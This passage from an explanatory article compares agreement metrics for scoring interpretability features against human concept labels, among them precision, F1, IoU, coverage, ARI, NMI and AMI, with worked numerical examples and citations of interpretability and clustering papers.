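# Choosing agreement metrics for comparing model features with human concept labels

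## What is compared when a model feature is scored against a human label?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Much of this work involves naming individual units. For example, a researcher sees that a unit is active on pictures of table lamps or on Arabic text, and names it "table lamp" or "Arabic script". An agreement metric scores such a name by measuring how closely two records of the same inputs match. One record shows how active the unit was on each input, and the other shows whether the concept was present according to people or something that stands in for them.

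Researchers have many such formulas to choose from. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one notation and finds that earlier studies used one or two metrics each, typically without justifying the choice. The choice matters because the same feature, label and data can give a near-perfect score on one metric and a poor score on another.

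### Neurons and learned features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer holds a list of numbers. A neuron is one entry in that list, and its value on a given input is its activation. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a neuron has an activation at every token. In an image network, a neuron usually has an activation at every position of a coarse grid over the picture.

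Many neurons are hard to name because they seem to track several concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept monosemantic. A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as its own direction (a weighted combination of neurons), with the directions overlapping.

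A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find those directions. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$, it produces the approximation

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction of length 1, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0$ is the amount of direction $i$ in this particular input. Training lowers the error of the approximation together with a penalty on the $f_i$, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any one input. The $f_i$ are the SAE's features, and their number is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

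That training doesn't refer to human concepts, so the features have to be named afterwards. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. An agreement metric gives "correspond" a precise meaning.

Researchers again disagree about whether the second network is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what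 makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some of this disagreement is about measurement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron counts as "monosemantic" can depend on what one treats as a single concept. For scoring, though, a neuron and an SAE latent are the same sort of object, a number that rises and falls with the input, so "feature" can refer to either.

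### When does a feature fire?

Most labels are yes or no, but activations are continuous, so many metrics need a cut-off above which the feature counts as active. Applying this cut-off, called binarization, can change the score a good deal, but papers rarely discuss it in detail.

For an SAE, the obvious cut-off is zero, because the encoder ends in a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is exactly off on most inputs. Bricken and colleagues studied one feature that fires on Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. The share was only 25% where the feature was barely active, and 98% where its activation was above 5. Raising the cut-off from zero to 5 therefore makes the feature a purer detector of Arabic, but excludes every Arabic token on which it was only weakly active.

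In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) set the cut-off as a fraction of the feature's largest activation on their data. They tried fractions from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the best-scoring one, which was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

An older method sets the threshold by fixing how often the feature fires. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gave each unit of an image network its own threshold, which the unit's activation exceeded at 0.5% of all positions. This makes units with very different activation scales comparable, but it does not carry over well to SAEs. If Arabic tokens are 0.13% of the data and account for 81% of the Arabic feature's firings, then the feature fires on at most about 0.16% of tokens (0.13 divided by 0.81). No threshold at or above zero would make it fire on 0.5%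 of them.

Pearson correlation avoids the problem by using the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the Arabic feature and their marker for Arabic script.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of human labels is a dataset that people have annotated. Bau and colleagues merged several image collections into one called Broden, which labels objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, in most cases pixel by pixel. This let them test each unit against 1,197 concepts. They acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it tracks something absent from the list, even if it does so reliably.

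Sometimes a program can do the labelling. Karvonen and colleagues worked with language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where the rules of the game determine whether "there is a knight on F3" is true at a given move. For chess, twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such labels. Bricken and colleagues also compute their Arabic marker, using the Unicode blocks that make up the script. They acknowledge that they picked features that could be labelled this way. A program that recognises text about fantasy games would be much harder to write.

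Crowd raters usually judge only whether a label fits the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Bau and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 images with the regions that most activated a unit highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, among units that raters had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatically chosen names. A second group of raters accepted 91% of the names that humans had written, so raters do not always agree even with human labels. Because the workers saw only regions where the unit fired strongly, their answers about the phrase "table lamp" could not reveal a lamp that the unit had missed. The design limits cost, since most concepts are absent from most images in a random sample and raters would have to be paid to check those images too.

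Language models have taken over much of this work. In the procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, one prompt asks a model to name what a feature's most activating texts have in common, and another asks a model to mark which texts in a sample contain the named concept. The score is the agreement between those marks and the feature's values. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model the description of a neuron and asked it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage; it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. (Random text is a fairly easy contrast, and a near miss on a related topic would presumably be harder.)

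One can also generate inputs from a prompt and use the prompt as the label. Oikarinen and colleagues see a built-in flaw in this method. It labels pictures generated from the prompt "dog" as dogs and the ordinary pictures used for contrast as dog-free, although some of those contain dogs.

### One feature against one label

Each input has a firing record and a label, so it falls into one of four cells. If we treat the feature as a detector and the label as the truth, a true positive (TP) is an input that carries the label and makes the feature fire. A false positive (FP) makes the feature fire but lacks the label, a false negative (FN) carries the label but doesn't make the feature fire, and a true negative (TN) does neither. This framing is natural, especially because people do want to use features as detectors. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone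 and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text and found them generally better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on labelled inputs, and recall is the share of labelled inputs on which the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues call roughly these quantities "specificity" and "sensitivity", so the 81% for Arabic is a precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of inputs with both the firing and the label divided by the number with at least one of them.

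Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example of how these scores can differ. It uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" feature fires only on the first three. Suppose nobody knows yet what the feature detects, and there are four candidate labels.

| Label | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
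| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". It does not penalize a label that is too broad, because widening a label never turns a hit into a false alarm. Even the label "picture" would have a precision of 1 for any feature. Recall does not penalize a label that is too narrow, so it is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", and for any other label that applies only to pictures on which the feature fires. IoU is 1 only for "pet", since a mismatch in either direction enlarges the union without enlarging the intersection. F1 is also highest for "pet".

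The original example has the precision and recall columns the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as the predictor and the feature's firing as the truth to predict, because they think an explanation should let a person simulate the feature. Their "recall" is therefore the share of firings that carry the label, which is called precision when the feature is the detector. Their warning that recall favours generic labels applies to precision under that convention. They call the choice arbitrary and note that the literature is split on it. Swapping the roles doesn't change F1, IoU, accuracy or Pearson correlation, but it does change balanced accuracy and the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, which summarise performance over all cut-offs.

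A more realistic example is an image unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels, all inside regions labelled "bed", when beds cover 5% of pixels. Its precision is 1, its recall and IoU are both 0.1, and its F1 is about 0.18. A crowd rater who saw only the strongest firings would judge the unit a perfect bed detector, even though it misses 90% of bed pixels and would be useless for finding all the beds.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector when its IoU with a label exceeded 0.04. This threshold is less lenient than it looks, because the activation cut-off limits the IoU a unit can reach. If a unit fires on 0.5% of the scored pixels and the label covers a larger share, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005 divided by the label's share. Even a perfectly placed unit therefore cannot pass the threshold for a label that covers more than 12.5% of those pixels. Still, an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1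 of just under 0.08, which is weak agreement for a unit called a detector. Bau and colleagues found that stricter or looser thresholds changed the number of detectors in every network but left the order of the networks stable.

### Clusterings and whole dictionaries

Two other comparisons are also described as "agreement with human concepts", so readers can easily mistake a score from one for a score from another.

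In the first kind of comparison, a researcher groups items by how similar their representations in the model are, and asks whether the groups match human categories. Both groupings are partitions, meaning that each item belongs to exactly one group. Suppose a clustering puts two dogs and a cat in cluster A and a bear, a monkey and a flamingo in cluster B, while the human categories are mammal and bird. The contingency table then has one row for cluster A (3 mammals, 0 birds) and one for cluster B (2 mammals, 1 bird). Neither cluster is proposed as a detector for a category, so there are no false positives to count. Instead, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) uses pairs of items to measure whether items that share a cluster tend to share a category, and normalized and adjusted mutual information (NMI and AMI) measure this using information theory. SAE features do not form a partition. Bricken and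 colleagues found several features for Arabic and related scripts in one dictionary, and where the main one did not fire on the prefix "al-", another did.

The remaining comparison sets a whole dictionary against a list of concepts. It builds on the 2x2 table, with a matching step and an averaging or counting step on top. Karvonen and colleagues call their version coverage:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

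Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of concepts and $\phi_{i,t}$ is feature $i$ made binary at cut-off $t$. For each concept one finds the feature and the cut-off with the highest F1, and then one averages those best scores over the list. When researchers know the true feature directions, as in artificial test models, they can match directions instead and report the mean matched cosine. (Papers abbreviate this MCC, unfortunately also the usual abbreviation for the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score for a single 2x2 table.)

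Coverage can overstate the share of concepts that a dictionary has detectors for, because one feature can be the best match for every concept on the list. Suppose a dictionary's only feature is the "pets" feature, and the list is dog, cat, pet and animal. The best F1 scores are 0.80, 0.50, 1 and 0.67, which average to a coverage of 0.74. Bau and colleagues instead keep only the top-ranked label for each unit in a layer and count the distinct concepts among those labels. By that count, the same dictionary detects one concept out of four.

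Karvonen and colleagues also tried a summary that scores features as a group. For each fact about the board, they used 1,000 games to find all the features with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the fact whenever any of those features fired, and computed F1 for the reconstructed board. A feature that fires only on one common arrangement of pieces has low recall for "knight on F3" and adds little to coverage, but it can still improve this score if it helps other features reconstruct the board correctly.

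Averaging can also make the choice between F1 and IoU matter. For single labels, F1 equals 2·IoU/(1+IoU), so the two metrics always rank a pair of labels the same way, and Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference which one to use for such comparisons. But suppose one dictionary matches two concepts with IoUs of 1 and 0, and another matches them with 0.4 and 0.4. The first dictionary has the higher mean IoU (0.5 versus 0.4), but the second has the higher mean F1 (0.57 versus 0.5), because F1 gives relatively more credit to intermediate matches.

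## How do partition indices turn a table of counts into one score?

The contingency table contains all the evidence about how well a clustering agrees with human categories. Statisticians have proposed many ways to reduce that table to one number. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, mention a list of 28 indices based on counting pairs of items and call the choice among them difficult and confusing.

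Suppose people sort twelve words into six animals (dog, cat, horse, wolf, tiger, salmon), four foods (bread, cheese, rice, bacon) and two colours (red, blue). A clustering reproduces these categories, except that it puts bacon with the animals and salmon with the foods.

| | Animals | Foods | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
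| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Only two of the twelve words in this table are out of place. Purity is 0.83, the Rand index is 0.76, NMI is 0.59, AMI is 0.48 and ARI is 0.45. A reader who saw only the ARI might think the clustering was about half wrong.

In the formulas below, $n_{ij}$ is the number of words in cluster $i$ and category $j$, $a_i$ is the size of cluster $i$, $b_j$ is the size of category $j$, and $N$ is the number of words.

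### Purity

The simplest approach gives each cluster the name of its most common category and counts the words that get the right name:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j n_{ij} = \frac{5+3+2}{12} = 0.83$$

Purity is easy to interpret, but it doesn't penalize splitting a category across clusters. Twelve clusters of one word each would have a purity of 1, although they group nothing. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, describe purity as measuring homogeneity (each cluster holds one category) but not completeness (each category stays in one cluster).

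Part of the problem is that several clusters can be given the same name. *Normalised Clustering Accuracy* (Gagolewski, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to match clusters and categories one to one so that as many words as possible are correct. This leaves the example at 0.83, but the score for the twelve one-word clusters falls to 3/12, or 0.25, because only three of them can be matched to a category.

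Matching also ignores how the unmatched words are distributed, and one-to-one pairing does not fix this. Rosenberg and Hirschberg's example amounts to fifteen items in three categories of five, grouped into three clusters that each hold three items from their matched category. In the first version, the other two items in each cluster come from two different categories. In the second, they come from the same category. Purity is 0.6 in both versions, although the clusters in the second are less mixed.

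### Pairs of words

One way to compare the partitions without using group names is to check, for every pair of words, whether the two are in the same group. Twelve words make $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs, and a group of $m$ words contains $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$ of them. The categories contain 15, 6 and 1 pairs, for a total of 22. The clusters have the same sizes, so they also contain 22. Two words are together in both partitions if they are in the same cell of the contingency table. The cell of five words has 10 such pairs, the cell of three has 3, the cell of two has 1, and the cells with one word have none, for a total of 14. By subtraction, 8 pairs are together only in the categories, 8 are together only in the clusters, and 36 are apart in both.

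| | Same category | Different categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Different clusters | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 22 | 44 | 66 |

This 2x2 table has the same form as the one for a feature and a label, but it counts pairs of words instead of inputs, so all the detector metrics apply. Pair precision, the share of same-cluster pairs that are also same-category pairs, is 14/22, and so is pair recall. *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) reports that every index designed for partitions has a forerunner in the older literature on 2x2 tables.

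The Rand index, from 1971, is plain accuracy on this table. The Fowlkes-Mallows index, from 1983, is the geometric mean of pair precision and pair recall:

$$\text{Rand} = \frac{14+36}{66} = 0.76 \qquad \text{Fowlkes-Mallows} = \frac{14}{\sqrt{22 \times 22}} = 0.64$$

The two differ in whether they count the 36 pairs that are apart in both partitions as agreement. This matters a great deal because nearly all the agreement in most data is of that kind. Two words picked at random usually belong to different categories and land in different clusters, even if the clustering is poor. Warrens and van der Hoef conclude that the Rand index will generally lie between 0.70 and 1.00 for this reason. It can reach 0 only when one partition puts everything in a single group and the other puts every item in its own group, as Vinh and colleagues point out, so low values almost never occur.

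Hubert and Arabie's adjusted Rand index, from 1985, fixes the bottom of the scale at the agreement one would expect by chance. Write $T$ for the number of pairs together in both partitions (14), $P$ for the pairs together in the clusters (22), $Q$ for the pairs together in the categories (22), and $M$ for all pairs (66). Now shuffle the words at random among the clusters while keeping every cluster the same size. (This is the usual null model, though not the only possible one.) Any given pair of words then has a chance of $P/M$, here one third, of landing in the same cluster. So of the $Q$ same-category pairs, one expects $PQ/M$ to be together in the clusters too, which is 7.33. The ARI measures how far the observed count has moved from that number towards its maximum:

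$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - PQ/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q) - PQ/M} = \frac{14 - 7.33}{22 - 7.33} = 0.45$$

If the two partitions share fewer pairs than chance would give them, the ARI is negative.

One could also start from the Rand index. Its expected value under the same shuffling is 0.556, and $(0.758-0.556)/(1-0.556)$ is again 0.45. F1 on pairs starts at 0.64, has an expected value of 0.33, and also ends at 0.45. *On Similarity Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables and Correction for Chance* (Warrens, 2008) shows that the formulas behind the Rand index and F1 become equivalent after correction, whatever expectation one uses. Many pair-counting indices are therefore the same index once they are corrected for chance.

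### The ARI is Cohen's kappa on pairs

People who collect human labels will have met this correction before. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is a standard measure of agreement between two raters who label the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other.

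We can treat the clustering and the human categories as two raters that label each of the 66 pairs "same group" or "different groups". They agree on 50 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.758, which is the Rand index. Each labels a third of the pairs "same group", so by chance both would label 1/9 of the pairs "same group" and 4/9 "different groups", which makes $p_e$ 5/9, or 0.556. Kappa is then 0.45, which equals the ARI. *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* (Warrens, 2008) shows that the two are always equal. *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) describes them as the same adjustment, applied to agreement over items for kappa and over pairs for the ARI.

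The standards used for kappa between annotators don't apply to an ARI. If the three clusters are named "animals", "foods" and "colours" and kappa is computed on the words themselves, the agreement is 10/12, the expected agreement is $(36+16+4)/144 = 0.39$, and kappa is 0.73. Kappa on the pairs, which is the ARI, is 0.45 for the same errors, partly because each misplaced word creates many wrong pairs. Bacon is apart from three other foods and together with five animals, which makes eight wrong pairs, and salmon accounts for another eight. Two wrong words out of twelve (17%) therefore become sixteen wrong pairs out of 66 (24%), while chance would produce a lower rate of disagreement on pairs than on words.

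The 66 pairs are also not independent, since they all come from the same twelve words. An error bar for kappa that assumed independence would probably be far too narrow.

### Information

The other large family asks how much one learns about a word's category from knowing its cluster. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a word drawn at random, the entropy of its category $C$ is

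$$H(C) = -\sum_j \frac{b_j}{N}\log_2\frac{b_j}{N} = 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459 \text{ bits}$$

where the three terms belong to animals, foods and colours. A single all-inclusive category would have an entropy of 0, because there would be nothing to find out. The entropy of the cluster $K$, $H(K)$, is also 1.459 bits here, since the cluster sizes are the same.

The mutual information compares each cell of the contingency table with the count it would have if clusters and categories had nothing to do with each other:

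$$I(K;C) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i\,b_j}$$

The cell for cluster 1 and animals holds 5 words. If clusters and categories were independent, its expected count would be $6 \times 6/12 = 3$, so it contributes $\tfrac{5}{12}\log_2\tfrac{5}{3} = 0.307$ bits. Foods in cluster 2 contribute 0.292 bits and colours in cluster 3 contribute 0.431. The other two nonempty cells each hold 1 word where 2 would be expected, so each contributes −0.083. Empty cells contribute nothing. The sum is 0.864 bits, so knowing a word's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its category from 1.459 bits to 0.595.

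Normalized mutual information divides by an entropy, so that identical partitions score 1:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{0.864}{1.459} = 0.59$$

That formula is less definite than it looks, because there are two entropies to divide by. In this example they happen to be equal. They differ as soon as the two partitions have groups of different sizes. Consider another clustering of the same words that gets foods and colours exactly right but divides the six animals into two clusters of three. The cluster now determines the category completely, so the mutual information is the full 1.459 bits, while the entropy of the clusters rises to 1.959. The score depends on the normalizer:

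| Mutual information divided by | NMI of the clustering that splits the animals |
|---|---|
| the smaller entropy | 1.00 |
| the geometric mean of the two | 0.86 |
| the arithmetic mean of the two | 0.85 |
| the larger entropy | 0.74 |

All four are in use under the name NMI. Vinh and colleagues use the geometric mean in their 2009 paper. Lim (2024), in *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection*, uses the arithmetic mean and mentions the larger and the smaller entropy as alternatives. Two papers can therefore correctly report different NMIs for the same table, and an NMI is hard to compare with others unless its normalizer is stated.

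The ARI involves a similar choice of maximum. Its formula uses the average of $P$ and $Q$, which gives 0.66 for the clustering that splits the animals. Lippitt and colleagues describe a variant that uses the smaller of the two, which would give 1. Using the smaller entropy or the smaller pair count avoids penalizing a clustering that only subdivides the human categories. Whether that is desirable depends on the researcher's question.

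The V-measure, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg introduced, makes the two kinds of error visible:

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)} \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(K\mid C)}{H(K)}$$

$H(C\mid K)$ is the uncertainty about the category that remains once the cluster is known, 0.595 bits in the twelve-word example, and $H(K\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once the category is known. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, optionally with more weight on one of them. Since homogeneity equals $I/H(C)$ and completeness equals $I/H(K)$, their unweighted harmonic mean is $2I/(H(C)+H(K))$. This is NMI with the arithmetic mean as normalizer, so the unweighted V-measure adds no evidence when a paper already reports that NMI. Homogeneity and completeness are more useful separately than combined. For the clustering that splits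 the animals, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.74, which means the clusters are pure but too fine. In the original example both are 0.59.

Unlike purity, the V-measure also depends on the words outside each cluster's main category. Both clusterings of the fifteen items had a purity of 0.6, but Rosenberg and Hirschberg report a V-measure of 0.14 for the one with scattered leftovers and 0.39 for the tidier one. The ARI also differs, at 0.02 and 0.16.

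Variation of information adds up the two remaining uncertainties and leaves them in bits:

$$\text{VI} = H(C\mid K) + H(K\mid C) = 0.595 + 0.595 = 1.19 \text{ bits}$$

Variation of information (VI) is a distance, so 0 means identical and larger is worse. It is a metric in the mathematical sense, so the distance between two partitions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Its changes are also local, meaning that the effect of splitting a cluster doesn't depend on how the items outside it are grouped. Splitting the six animals into two equal halves in an otherwise perfect clustering adds 0.5 bits, which is one bit weighted by the half of the words that the split affects, however the other six words are arranged. The drawback is that VI's upper limit depends on the data. Vinh and colleagues caution that a VI of 0.3 need not be better than one of 0.5 if the two have different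 upper bounds.

### Subtracting chance information

Mutual information is never negative, and even a random clustering will match the categories a little by chance, so its NMI is positive on average. This average grows with the number of clusters. In the extreme case of twelve one-word clusters, NMI with the arithmetic mean is 0.58, almost the same as for the sensible clustering in the example.

Adjusted mutual information, which Vinh and colleagues proposed in 2009, subtracts the amount expected by chance. They use the same shuffling as Hubert and Arabie, with all group sizes fixed. The number of words that cluster $i$ and category $j$ share then follows a hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. One averages each cell's contribution over that distribution and adds up the cells:

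$$E[I] = \sum_{i,j}\sum_{n} P_{ij}(n)\,\frac{n}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n}{a_i b_j}$$

Here $n$ runs over the possible overlaps, and an overlap of 0 contributes nothing. $P_{ij}(n)$ is the probability that cluster $i$ and category $j$ share exactly $n$ words. To get it, one counts the ways to fill the cluster with $n words from the category and the rest from outside it, and divides by the number of ways to fill the cluster with any words at all.

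For the two colours and the cluster of two words, the calculation is short. A random pair of words contains exactly one colour with probability 20/66, which would contribute 0.132 bits, and both colours with probability 1/66, which would contribute 0.431. The expected contribution is $0.132 \times 20/66 + 0.431 \times 1/66 = 0.047$ bits. The same calculation for all nine cells gives a total of 0.323 bits, so

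$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H(K)+H(C)) - E[I]} = \frac{0.864 - 0.323}{1.459 - 0.323} = 0.48$$

The twelve one-word clusters have an AMI of 0. However the words are shuffled, a word's cluster still determines its category, so the expected information equals the observed information. As with NMI, one can choose which average to use in the denominator.

### Why the five grades differ

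The scores differ partly because the indices give different average scores to random clusterings. The last column below shows this average for each index, taken over all ways of shuffling the twelve words among clusters of 6, 4 and 2.

| Index | What it counts | Score | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | words | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Rand | pairs | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| NMI | bits | 0.59 | 0.22 |
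| AMI | bits | 0.48 | 0 |
| ARI | pairs | 0.45 | 0 |

Random clusters of these sizes already reach an average purity of 0.58, so a purity of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks next to an NMI of 0.59. Rescaling purity like the other indices, so that its chance average becomes 0, lowers it to 0.60. The scores then range from 0.45 to 0.60 instead of from 0.45 to 0.83, which means that more than half of the original spread came from purity's different zero point.

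The rest comes from the unit of counting. Large groups contain disproportionately many pairs because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size, whereas a group's share of the entropy does not grow quadratically.

| | Animals | Foods | Colours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Pairs within the category | 15 | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| Of these, pairs also together in a cluster | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
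| Contribution to entropy (bits) | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.431 | 1.459 |
| Contribution to mutual information (bits) | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.864 |

The clustering gets the colours exactly right, which supplies half of the mutual information but only one of the 14 shared pairs, so the AMI is slightly higher than the ARI. The ARI can be the higher of the two if the mistakes fall elsewhere. Suppose the clustering keeps all six animals together and instead swaps a food with a colour, so that blue sits with bread, cheese and rice while bacon sits with red. Two words are still out of place, and purity is still 0.83, but the ARI rises from 0.45 to 0.73 while the AMI rises only from 0.48 to 0.62. An error among the animals lowers the ARI much more than one among the colours.

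Warrens and van der Hoef make this weighting explicit. They show that the ARI is a weighted average of chance-corrected scores for the individual groups, with each group's number of pairs as its weight. In the original example the animals score 0.50, the foods 0.25 and the colours 1.00. With weights of 15, 6 and 1 the average is 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.58. (In general one averages over the groups of both partitions, but here the two sides give the same result.)

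They also construct two tables of 56 items with groups of 20, 20, 8 and 8. The ARI is 0.90 when the clustering recovers the large groups perfectly and mixes the two small ones evenly, but 0.36 when it recovers the small groups and mixes the large ones. Some drop is reasonable, since 40 items are mixed up in the second table and only 16 in the first. NMI falls from 0.85 to 0.62, so its shortfall from 1 grows by a factor of 2.5, as does the number of mixed items. The ARI's shortfall grows more than sixfold.

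Real data can be more lopsided than this. Warrens and van der Hoef also compare a four-cluster solution for 336 *E. coli* proteins with the proteins' eight classes, and get an ARI of 0.73 and a Rand index of 0.89. The largest class has 43% of the proteins but 67% of the same-class pairs. The five smallest classes together have 19% of the proteins but only about 5% of the pairs, so the ARI would be nearly the same whether or not the clustering had found them. Warrens and van der Hoef recommend reporting scores for individual groups alongside or instead of the overall score, which seems sensible when the small groups are of interest.

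Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, place the ARI and AMI in a single family of corrected measures with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 2, which squares the group shares, gives the ARI, and letting the exponent approach 1 gives the AMI. They also say there is little guidance on when to use each.

Two indices can also share a zero point without sharing a scale. Lim's resampled mutual information computes normalized mutual information on the table of pairs and, like the ARI and AMI, has an expected value near 0 for random clusterings. Its value for the twelve words is 0.16. Gagolewski gives a clearer case, a clustering that misplaces only 5 of 120 points but gets quite different values on different indices. So an agreement of 0.5 means little without the name of the index, and a ranking of two clusterings is safe only if both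 were scored on the same index.

### The partition assumption

All of these indices assume partitions, where each word belongs to exactly one category, but salmon is both an animal and a food. If the raters could label it as both, the category totals would add up to thirteen for twelve words, and the shares in the entropy formula would no longer sum to 1. Salmon and bacon would share one category but differ in another, so it would be unclear which cell of the table of pairs they belong in.

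A researcher can force SAE features into a partition, for example by assigning each token to its most active feature, but this discards any other features that fired on that token. Tokens on which no feature fires would need a leftover group, and if that group were large, pairs of tokens within it could dominate the ARI. Indices for overlapping groups exist, but they define agreement between groupings differently.

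## What does correction for chance remove?

Cohen's kappa, the ARI and the AMI all come from one formula. It takes a raw score $S$, subtracts the average score $E[S]$ that a random process would give, and divides by the gap between that average and a maximum:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{S - E[S]}{S_{\max} - E[S]}$$

The random process is the null model. In the twelve-word example, where a clustering misplaced bacon and salmon, the three indices put these numbers into the formula:

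| Index | Raw score | $S$ | $E[S]$ | $S_{\max}$ | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | share of words with the right name | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.73 |
| ARI | share of pairs in agreement (Rand index) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.45 |
| AMI | mutual information in bits | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 0.48 |

Correction for chance removes the average score that random groupings of the same kind would get. The adjusted score is the fraction of the possible improvement over that average that the clustering achieved, so it depends a good deal on which random groupings count as "the same kind".

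### Why scores go below zero

Because 0 is the average score for random clusterings, some of them must score below it. There are 13,860 ways to divide the twelve words into clusters of 6, 4 and 2. Their ARIs average exactly 0, but 59% are negative, balanced by a smaller number of high values. The lowest is −0.16, and only 0.7% reach 0.45. An ARI of −0.1 on a table this small is therefore an ordinary result for a clustering unrelated to the categories.

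A perfectly uninformative table can score slightly below 0. Gagolewski gives an example with categories of 42, 30 and 36 items, each spread evenly over three clusters. Its ARI is −0.019 because random shuffling usually spreads items less evenly, which puts more pairs together in both partitions. Gagolewski argues that negative values are hard to interpret, especially since the lowest possible value depends on the size of the table, and prefers an index with a minimum of 0. A reviewer of the paper disagreed, finding it useful to see when a result was worse than average. The reviewer's view seems better for anyone who averages scores over many comparisons. Replacing the negative ARIs of the random twelve-word clusterings with 0 would raise their average from 0 to about 0.05, which undoes part of the correction.

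### Three definitions of chance

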